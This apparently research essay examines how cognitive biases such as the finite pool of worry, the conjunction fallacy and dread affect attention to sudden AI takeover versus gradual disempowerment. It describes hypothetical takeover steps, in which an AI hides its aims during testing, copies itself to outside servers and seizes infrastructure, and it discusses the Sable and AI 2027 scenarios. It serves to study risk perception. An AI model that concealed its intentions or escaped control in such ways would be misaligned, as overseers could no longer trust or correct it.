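In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a **finite pool of worry**, so that when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. Research on the 2008 recession seemed to support her, because concern about climate change fell as concern about the economy rose.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33%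 chose COVID-19.

Over the same period, people tweeted about climate change much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of UK tweets with a recorded location in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. Competition from COVID-19 may not explain the whole fall, since large climate protests in 2019 may have raised the earlier figure.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They therefore distinguish a finite pool of attention from the finite pool of worry, for which they found limited evidence. They measured attention by asking people about it and tracking Twitter and the news, so their results cover what people notice and discuss but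 not how institutions spend money.

Other studies have found that worry can also fall. *The impact of Ukraine’s war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (2025) reports that concern about climate change fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the three months after Russia's full-scale invasion. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) reports that people considered air pollution less risky during the pandemic, and that their lower exposure to it did not explain the change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review other mixed results, including a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. On balance, the evidence that one threat draws attention away from others is stronger than the evidence that it reduces worry about them.

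### Budgets, legislation and working time

People can become more worried about every risk at once, but a researcher can't spend the same hour on two problems. Attention to one risk could therefore reduce the work institutions do on others, even if it doesn't make people less worried about them.

With money, it is less certain that one risk gains at another's expense, because the total budget can grow. Suppose funders spend $70 million a year on existential risk from AI and $30 million on its present harms. If the total is fixed, an extra $10 million for existential risk has to come from present harms. But publicity about catastrophe might attract new donors and raise the two amounts to $110 million and $40 million. Work on present harms would then receive more money but a smaller share, 27% instead of 30%. Whether it gained or lost overall depends on what it would have received without the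 publicity. It would be $10 million better off if its funding would otherwise have stayed at $30 million, but $20 million worse off if its funding would otherwise have risen to $60 million.

No study appears to have estimated whether funding for one AI risk reduces funding for another. The $336 million that Loi and colleagues cite shows that one grant-maker spent heavily on alignment, but that money might otherwise have gone to pandemic prevention or another cause unrelated to AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, which rules out a collapse in their funding but not slower growth. Loi and colleagues make a stronger case about the alignment budget itself, arguing that research on existential risk takes a substantial part of it and leaves less for problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

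The evidence on legislation is also indirect. Swoboda and colleagues observe that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These politicians did not abandon present harms, but the examples are a few years old and don't show whether they would have done more about those harms if catastrophic risks had drawn less attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, but the warning is not evidence that policymakers were distracted.

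Research on climate policy comes closer to a test. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. A similar experiment on AI could measure support for particular bills. To study legislatures, researchers could compare how many hours committees spent on each kind of harm before and after a surge of publicity about extinction, allowing for the general growth of interest in AI.

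### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

None of this evidence settles whether sudden takeover draws attention away from gradual disempowerment. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential risks with immediate ones. Gradual disempowerment has features of both, because its outcome is existential but it could begin with job losses, which they counted as an immediate harm. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment comparing sudden takeover with gradual disempowerment.

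There are reasons to expect takeover and slow decline to compete more strongly with each other than with present harms. Work on both depends on many of the same funders and researchers, while much of the work on present harms has its own. Timing also matters, because bias and misinformation already exist, whatever happens later, but a takeover within a few years would interrupt a decline that takes decades. Someone who becomes convinced that takeover is close therefore has a reason to work less on slow decline, even without any psychological bias.

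Familiarity may also help concern about a risk persist. Evensen and colleagues suggest that concern about climate change survived the pandemic because it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea, so concern about it may be easier to displace.

The takeover and slow scenarios both assume that AI will become better than people at most important work. An argument that convinces someone of this makes both seem more plausible to them, so publicity about takeover could also interest new people in the slow scenario.

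Takeover scenarios might also draw more attention because of their form. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect risks with complex causal chains. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, which makes cooperation harder, until societies can no longer deal with existential threats. They consider this as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that showing a bias against it would take empirical research. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the "very vivid pictures" in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

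Price's rule gives no reason to prefer either scenario, because a permanent loss of human influence would be a disaster whether it took a month or a century. An experiment on how people divide effort between the two would need a limited resource. Researchers could give grant-makers a takeover story, an equally long account of gradual disempowerment, or neither, and then ask how much each scenario worries them and how they would divide a fixed sum. A fixed sum makes any gain for one scenario a loss for the other, so some participants should also be able to request a larger budget.

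## Checking whether a detailed story has inflated its own probability

Takeover may attract more attention than gradual disempowerment partly because detailed stories can lead people to overestimate its probability. Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability. For example, AI systems are less likely to copy themselves to outside servers and then seize the power grid than to seize the grid by any means, because they could also seize it without copying themselves first. Psychologists have found several ways in which people's estimates break this rule. Their experiments concern words, diseases and diplomatic crises, and none appears to have used an AI takeover. The results therefore suggest what kind of error to look for in an AI scenario, but not how large it is.

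### Examples that come easily to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another experiment, people heard 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

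Tversky and Kahneman also asked participants how many different committees could be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, since choosing eight members means leaving out two, but participants thought there were more committees of two. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that committees of eight are hard to tell apart because any two of them share at least six members. The routes to gradual disempowerment also overlap, because most of them involve firms and governments handing work to AI. People may underestimate how many routes there are for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

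Nobody can look up the probability of an AI takeover. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people construct a story leading from the present to the event, then judge the event's probability by how plausible the story is or how easily it came to mind. They expected people to prefer simple stories in which few things change at once, and thought that one compelling story could stop others from coming to mind. They argued for these two claims but didn't test them. If they are right, people will be less drawn to stories of gradual disempowerment, in which wages, taxes and elections all change together.

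Other psychologists tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more probable. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did (Carroll 1978). Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. Asking an audience to "imagine humanity slowly losing influence", without helping them picture it, could therefore make that outcome seem less probable.

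### Newspapers and causes of death

In one experiment in *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told participants that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The table shows four of those causes, with the geometric mean of 39 people's estimates.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
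|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |

Participants generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which could happen just because people avoid very small and very large numbers. But this avoidance would not explain why they thought tornadoes killed five times as many people as lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to such errors. Over 184 days in 1975, their local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes.

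Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by counting the deaths reported in two newspapers. *Charting Death*, a later project on the same subject, quotes their finding that the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases. By the 1978 figures, diseases killed roughly 90 times as many people as homicide did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, cites their study in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He reports that the errors in people's estimates correlated with the newspapers' selective reporting at 0.85 and 0.89.

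Textbooks still use these studies to show that the news makes people overestimate dramatic dangers. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked the result against two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. He compared each cause's actual rank with its rank in the media and in people's estimates. The media ranked dramatic causes too high in all three countries, but people did so only in the original American data. With all three datasets combined, the evidence favoured drama having no effect on people's estimates by about seven to one. Estimates tended to follow the deaths people could recall among their friends, family and acquaintances.

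News coverage is still skewed. Our World in Data, a research website, compared the causes of US deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses again received a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, and heart disease a far smaller one (FlowingData, *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from*, 2025).

Pachur's result weakens the simplest explanation of how films and headlines might distort beliefs about AI, but it may not apply to AI takeover. People who estimate deaths from diabetes can discount the news because they know diabetics, whereas nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover to draw on. Pachur also studied only estimates of frequency, and he allows that coverage may still affect how dangerous something feels, which is closer to dread than to probability.

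In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments comparing vivid and dull versions of a message, and found little evidence that the vivid version had more influence on judgements. They suggested that vividness might matter more when several messages compete for attention, since participants in an experiment usually read whatever they are given. A meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola (2016) did find that vivid messages were more persuasive on average, but persuading someone to support a policy is different from raising their estimate of a probability. So a critic who calls a takeover story vivid has not yet given a reason to think that its readers overestimate its probability.

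### Forecasts that supply a cause

The evidence is stronger when the added detail is a plausible cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists call this error the **conjunction fallacy**.

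The same paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), reports similar results for 245 students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and a 3.1% chance to a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake. Adding a motive also made a story seem more likely. Other students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. They ranked "he killed one of his employees" as less likely than "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police".

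Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive to a story tends to make it seem more likely if the motive explains the action, seems fairly likely on its own and would not have occurred to the reader anyway. An AI system might hide its intentions because it expects a better chance later. That motive meets all three conditions for a newcomer to AI risk, but a researcher who has heard the argument for years would already have thought of it. If the pattern holds for AI, a takeover story with this motive should inflate a newcomer's estimate more than a specialist's.

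The Istanbul result can also be explained without assuming that the added detail misled anyone. The two groups were made up of different people, so no one contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A reader commenting on *Conjunction fallacy*, an online article about the effect, pointed out that knowing two estimates conflict does not reveal which one is wrong, or by how much to correct it. Someone who raises their estimate of AI takeover after reading a detailed story may have been misled by the detail, or they may have learned of a route they had never considered.

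The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when the question is about numbers of cases. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and has some sympathy with him. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had suffered one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. Only 25% did so when the question was "how many of the 100 participants", and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A forecaster can apply this to AI by imagining 100 possible futures, counting those with a takeover, and then counting those in which the takeover begins with a cyberattack.

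This kind of error can affect spending as well as beliefs. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) in which business students about to travel to Thailand would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home. Another group would pay only $7.44 for insurance that covered the entire trip, including that flight. He suspects that people would pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attacks from anywhere. He also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government guarded particular buildings against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

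An AI funder values part of a protection above the whole if it pays more to block one imagined escape route than to make every escape harder. There may be good reasons to give extreme outcomes extra weight in a decision, but they do not justify this mistake.

### Lists of possibilities

Estimates also depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with **support theory**. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a level of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

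*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If *A* consists of two separate cases, *A₁* and *A₂*, then *s*(*A*) is usually less than *s*(*A₁*) + *s*(*A₂*), because naming the cases reminds people of evidence that the general description did not. Splitting up a possibility in this way is called **unpacking**. In one study, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

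Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into typical examples did not change people's estimates, and unpacking it into untypical ones lowered them. They suggested that people already think of typical cases when they read the general description, and that untypical examples draw their attention away from this stronger evidence. A list of routes to gradual disempowerment that opened with AI-written poetry could therefore make people judge the scenario less likely than if they had seen no list.

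Omissions from a list matter even more. A **fault tree** is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and vandalism, and a final branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several branches missing. They should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", raising it from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

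Forecasting surveys carry the same risk. If a questionnaire offers takeover, misuse, war and "something else", respondents will probably assign too little probability to the last option, given everything it covers. A slow loss of influence would fall under "something else", and its low score would come from the questionnaire's design.

### A six-step takeover and five routes to decline

Suppose that a takeover story has six steps. A company builds a system that plans better than its staff, the system has aims that its makers did not intend, it hides them during testing, it copies itself to outside servers, it gains control of essential infrastructure, and governments fail to stop it. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the probability of the whole story is

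0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Disempowerment could happen by any of five dull routes. Firms could hand over management to AI, states could stop depending on taxpayers, armies could stop needing soldiers, officials could come to rely on advice they can't check, and AI could produce most of the culture that shapes people's opinions. If each route has a 7% chance of being enough to disempower people, and we assume for now that they are independent, the chance that none is enough is 0.93⁵, or about 70%. That leaves about a 30% chance that at least one is.

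Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. In his example, seven events with a 90% chance each will all occur about 48% of the time, and at least one of seven events with a 10% chance each will occur about 52% of the time. Few people would guess that the second probability is larger.

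The worked example doesn't show that slow decline is more probable than takeover. The 26% covers only one takeover story, and a second, independent route with a 10% chance would raise the total for takeover to 34%. The five slow routes are not really independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence in one institution weakens people's position in the others, so the routes would tend to succeed or fail together. Their combined probability would be 7% if all five happened in exactly the same futures, and 35% if no two ever happened together. Where it falls in that range depends mostly on how strongly the routes are linked, which can't be determined from a list of routes.

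### The opposite error

Multiplying can also make a likely event look almost impossible. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. Trump won. One result does not prove a forecast wrong, but the method was clearly flawed because the stages tested many of the same things. A candidate who had survived the first three had shown strengths that would help him in the next three.

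The takeover story has the same feature, because several of its steps depend on how capable AI becomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough to make each of the six steps 95% likely, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, which leaves each step only 20% likely. Averaged over both possibilities, each step still has an 80% chance. But the probability of all six is 59%, more than twice the 26% that came from treating the steps as independent. To get 59% by multiplying, a forecaster would have to use 91% for the second step, given that the first had happened, and higher figures for the later steps. People who estimate each step separately often forget to make this adjustment.

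Anyone who wants a low probability can also split the story into more steps. Twenty steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 12%, although each looks more secure than a step at 80%. If the twenty steps describe the same events as the original six at 80%, each should get 93.5%, and few people can tell 90% from 93.5% by intuition.

The same calculation applies to reassuring stories. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could be fatal. If each safeguard has an independent 90% chance of holding, there is only a 59% chance that all five will hold. Yet a long, specific list of safeguards tends to sound more convincing than a short one.

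### Detail in published scenarios

Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 chapter that vivid, specific scenarios can distort estimates of both danger and safety. He also noted that the availability heuristic may lead people to underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody remembers one. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) extend this analysis to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They expect a film about killer robots to make AI seem more dangerous and a film that portrays AI favorably to make it seem safer. They reviewed existing literature and ran no experiments, so they can identify possible errors but not which one has the larger effect.

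Seventeen years after his warning, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which itself contains a detailed story. A fictional company trains an AI system called Sable, which escapes, gathers resources in secret and later releases a virus that gives people cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would happen this way. They compare the problem to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a person can predict that they will lose but not which moves will be played.

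This reply is right that the book's thesis doesn't depend on the Sable story, which is very improbable. But the thesis does depend on other claims, including that such systems would acquire aims their makers did not intend and that people could not stop them. The story gives no evidence for these claims, because its authors decided what Sable wanted and what it could do. It can still help a reader who can't imagine how software could kill anyone. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible and can stimulate the imagination. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probability, and wrote of the "illusory insight" that scenarios often provide.

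*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is much more detailed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from 2025 through 2027 and includes predictions of computing power, revenue and test scores. During 2027, AI takes over the company's programming and then advances to superintelligence. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone.

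Its defenders say such detail makes a forecast easier to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander points to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a similar scenario Kokotajlo wrote four years earlier. He says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years since. This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, but one success is weak evidence for a method. Readers are also more likely to hear about a detailed forecast that came true than about the many that did not.

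Detail also gives critics something to test. In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of the mathematical models behind the scenario's dates. Nobody could have written it if Kokotajlo and his co-authors had said only that superintelligence might come soon.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. Its staff had written down a concrete path, and they checked whether events were roughly following it and estimated how fast. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

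The 65% depends on how the results are combined. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The scenario clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, where it had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. It had also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the assessment put the real gap at no more than two months.

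Another low grade concerned how much AI speeds up programmers. In a reply to readers (2026), the AI Futures Project said this grade was arguably too harsh. After the scenario came out, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so the scenario's starting figure had been too high, which made later progress look smaller.

At 65% of the predicted speed, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both dates are later than the story's, so the two didn't treat the story they co-wrote as their best guess.

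The people who made the predictions also graded them, although they published their figures for others to check. They admit that some predictions were easy, since part of what the scenario described was already true when it came out. A reader who commented on the assessment saw a larger gap in it, because test scores and revenue can be graded, but the scenario's claims about whether its AI systems share human aims are "essentially unfalsifiable" until something goes badly wrong.

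The graded part of the story is also of limited use in this comparison. *AI 2027* and a gradual disempowerment story both open with AI agents that improve quickly and spread through companies, so a good grade for 2025 makes both more likely. In the six-step example, confirming the first step would raise the probability of the takeover story from 26% to 33%, and it might raise that of the slow routes by as much or more. Only predictions on which the two accounts differ, such as whether systems hide their abilities during tests or whether wages fall as a share of national income, can favour one over the other.

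### A checklist for scenarios

Knowing about these errors may not be enough to avoid them. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about sources of bias and asked them to avoid these biases, but the participants could not. The following checks are more specific than a general warning, and unlike the training and group procedures that forecasters also use, they need only pencil and paper.

1. **Multiply the steps.** Write the story as a series of events, and give each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Compare the product with the estimate you had before you started. If the product is far lower, the story may have sounded more probable than its parts. Before accepting the lower figure, look for a common cause behind several steps and for other routes to the same end. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend drawing up a longer list of possibilities than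 first comes to mind before choosing among them.

2. **Write the rival scenario to the same depth.** If the takeover story names a company, a date and a motive, the slow story needs a country, a tax law and an election. Use typical examples, and give both stories about the same length. Then estimate both again. An estimate that moves a great deal because of two invented pages was not based on much evidence.

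3. **Check that exclusive outcomes sum to one.** Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment can overlap, as in Christiano's scenario of a slow build-up that ends in a sudden revolt, so ask which will happen *first* this century and include "neither". Someone who considers each outcome separately might give takeover 50%, gradual disempowerment 40% and neither 30%. These add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 42%, 33% and 25%, but that assumes that all three were inflated in the same proportion. It is better to return first to the outcome with the most detailed story and ask what the estimate would be without it.

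## Separating how bad a scenario is from how much dread it causes

Someone who estimates probabilities well can still give a scenario too much attention because it frightens them. Psychologists use **dread** to mean the feeling that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Sudden takeover fits that description better than gradual disempowerment. Only some parts of the feeling correspond to a difference in harm, but a hazard that nobody can control may really be worse than one that people can, so a funder shouldn't simply discount whatever causes dread.

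### How psychologists measure dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of technologies that society already accepted. People seemed to tolerate more risk from activities they chose, such as sailing for pleasure, than from those he called involuntary. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg points out that this distinction was awkward, since nobody is really forced onto a car ferry, and that its faults encouraged others to look for better distinctions.

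In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the person exposed can control the risk, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Psychologists call this approach the **psychometric paradigm**.

Fischhoff and Slovic then used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines scales whose ratings rise and fall together into a single factor. Two factors accounted for most of the differences among hazards. The first, *dread*, combined scales such as fatality, catastrophe and lack of control. The second, *unknown risk*, covered hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a course page based on Slovic's work, lists further scales under dread, including whether the harm falls unfairly and whether it threatens future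 generations. The page gives nuclear power as an example of a dreaded hazard.

In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Its score for unknown risk mattered much less. He argued that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand these reactions.

### How much dread explains

Sjöberg thinks the method exaggerates the importance of dread. Fischhoff and Slovic analysed each hazard's average rating, and their factors appeared to explain 60% or more of the variance in perceived risk. When researchers analyse individual ratings, Sjöberg says, the figure falls to about 20%. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives a figure of perhaps 15% for the variance in how much people want a risk reduced, a measure closer to where attention goes.

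A made-up example shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose the variance in individual ratings is 100 units. Dread accounts for 20 units, other features of the hazards that affect everyone's ratings equally account for 10, and differences between individuals account for 70. Averaging over 100 people leaves the first two amounts unchanged but divides the third by 100, to 0.7. Dread now accounts for 20 of 30.7 units, or 65%, although nobody's feelings have changed.

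*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* adds that replications don't answer this objection if they all use the same misleading method. But *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the classic factors explain more about individuals than researchers had thought, so individual ratings may be more predictable than Sjöberg allows.

Averages are also the right measure for some purposes. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, and the nine scales explained 82% of the variance in average perceived risk. That result can help predict which hazards will cause a public outcry, but it is much less useful for explaining why a particular grant-maker prefers takeover research.

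The two factors are also less stable than textbooks suggest. Hussain and colleagues found one strong factor resembling dread, but their second factor didn't closely match unknown risk. *public health crisis as a stress test* reports on Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophe, dread and fatality always grouped into one factor, but for half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Feeling powerless may therefore be a different reaction from fearing mass death, so a person could feel powerless about gradual disempowerment without feeling terror.

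Sjöberg thinks people probably dread a risk because they believe it is large. A researcher who finds the argument for AI takeover convincing may dread it for that reason, in which case the dread isn't a sign of bias. Sjöberg also reports that nuclear waste experts rated risks in their own field lower than the public did, but that their judgements had a similar structure to the public's. AI safety researchers' judgements may have that structure too.

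### Where AI falls on these scales

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The table shows average ratings for four of the hazards on scales from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
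| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored highest of the seven hazards on unknown risk but only fourth on dread, just above the middle of the scale. Participants considered only internet browsing less risky. Those who dreaded AI more tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47. Dread therefore explained 22% of the variance in AI's perceived risk, close to Sjöberg's figure. For the other six hazards, it explained between 7% and 19%.

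Unknown risk had almost no correlation with how risky participants thought AI was (−0.05). If this also holds for specific AI scenarios, the novelty and delayed effects of gradual disempowerment won't make people consider it more dangerous.

However, Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI as software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images and video. A person who finds a chatbot moderately frightening might be terrified of an AI takeover. The large survey by Hussain and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it treats "artificial intelligence" as a single entry. Ratings can vary greatly with the task. A survey of a representative German sample by Brauner and colleagues covered 71 uses of AI, and *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports that people saw using AI to decide legal cases as risky and of little benefit to society. It also criticizes most surveys for asking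 how risky AI is without finding out what people are worried about.

In September 2026, James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explained public concern about AI in terms close to Slovic's. He told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, that people neither understand AI nor feel in control of it. This is an expert's interpretation, and the Italian ratings clearly support only the point about understanding. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) notes a lack of systematic research on how such perceptions form.

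How much dread a harm causes may depend on its source as well as its type. Roy-Stang and Davies expect people to be more concerned about a harm if it comes from an AI system they already dislike. Many people like the assistants and services that could slowly replace them, whereas a system that seizes power is an obvious enemy. Roy-Stang and Davies base their prediction on earlier research into emotion and judgement, and haven't tested it on AI.

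### One large loss or many small ones

Dread can lead people from a smaller danger to a larger one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that the switch caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of people killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the estimate to a full year and arrived at about 1,500 deaths.

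Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) attributed the rise in road deaths to stress instead. They found that deaths rose mainly in the north-east, near the attacks, where drivers in fatal crashes were also more likely to face alcohol or drug charges. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that deaths rose more in states where driving had increased more. Some of the extra deaths probably resulted from avoiding planes, but nobody observed those drivers' reasons for driving, and the estimate of 1,500 assumes that nothing else changed.

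An AI policy could cause a similar substitution. A government that feared an AI takeover might give one company exclusive control of advanced AI, and so make it easier for that company's owners to dominate everyone else.

Fear of sudden losses is sometimes reasonable, though. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that a disaster can harm a population more than a steady danger that kills the same number of people. Their simplest example has 40 people in four age groups, and each young adult has one child per period. If five young adults die at once, the population falls to 35 and then settles at 30. If one dies in each of five periods, the population also falls to 30, but takes longer. Adding up the gap between the two populations in each period (4 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1) shows that the sudden disaster causes the loss of 20 more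 periods of human life, because the victims die sooner and don't have the children they would have had.

Larger simulations mostly gave the same result. In one, based on the population of the United States, a fifth of an age group died either immediately or over ten years. Immediate deaths always caused a greater loss of years of life, especially when the victims were children or young adults. In a simulated group of 160 people, gradual deaths sometimes caused the greater loss when the victims were older. These are calculations about populations, so they show that a stronger reaction to sudden disasters *could* be sensible, but not that people react strongly for this reason.

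By the same reasoning, suddenness should count for little in AI scenarios. Suppose people either lose all their influence within one year or lose it at a steady rate over the following 40 years. The slower loss leaves them with half their influence on average during those 40 years, equivalent to 20 years of full influence. The sudden loss is therefore 25% larger over the next century (100 years of influence against 80), but only 2% larger over the next thousand years (1,000 against 980). Anyone who cares about these outcomes because they are permanent should think the speed of the loss matters little in itself.

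Dread also seems a poor guide to the size of a disaster. *The Risks We Dread* proposes that people are especially sensitive to events that could kill about as many people as they know, because early humans depended on small groups. According to Bodemer and colleagues, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that fear peaked for risks that kill around 100 people and rose no further for larger ones. If so, you can't tell from how strongly someone fears a disaster whether it is a plane crash or the end of civilisation.

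### How people judge extinction

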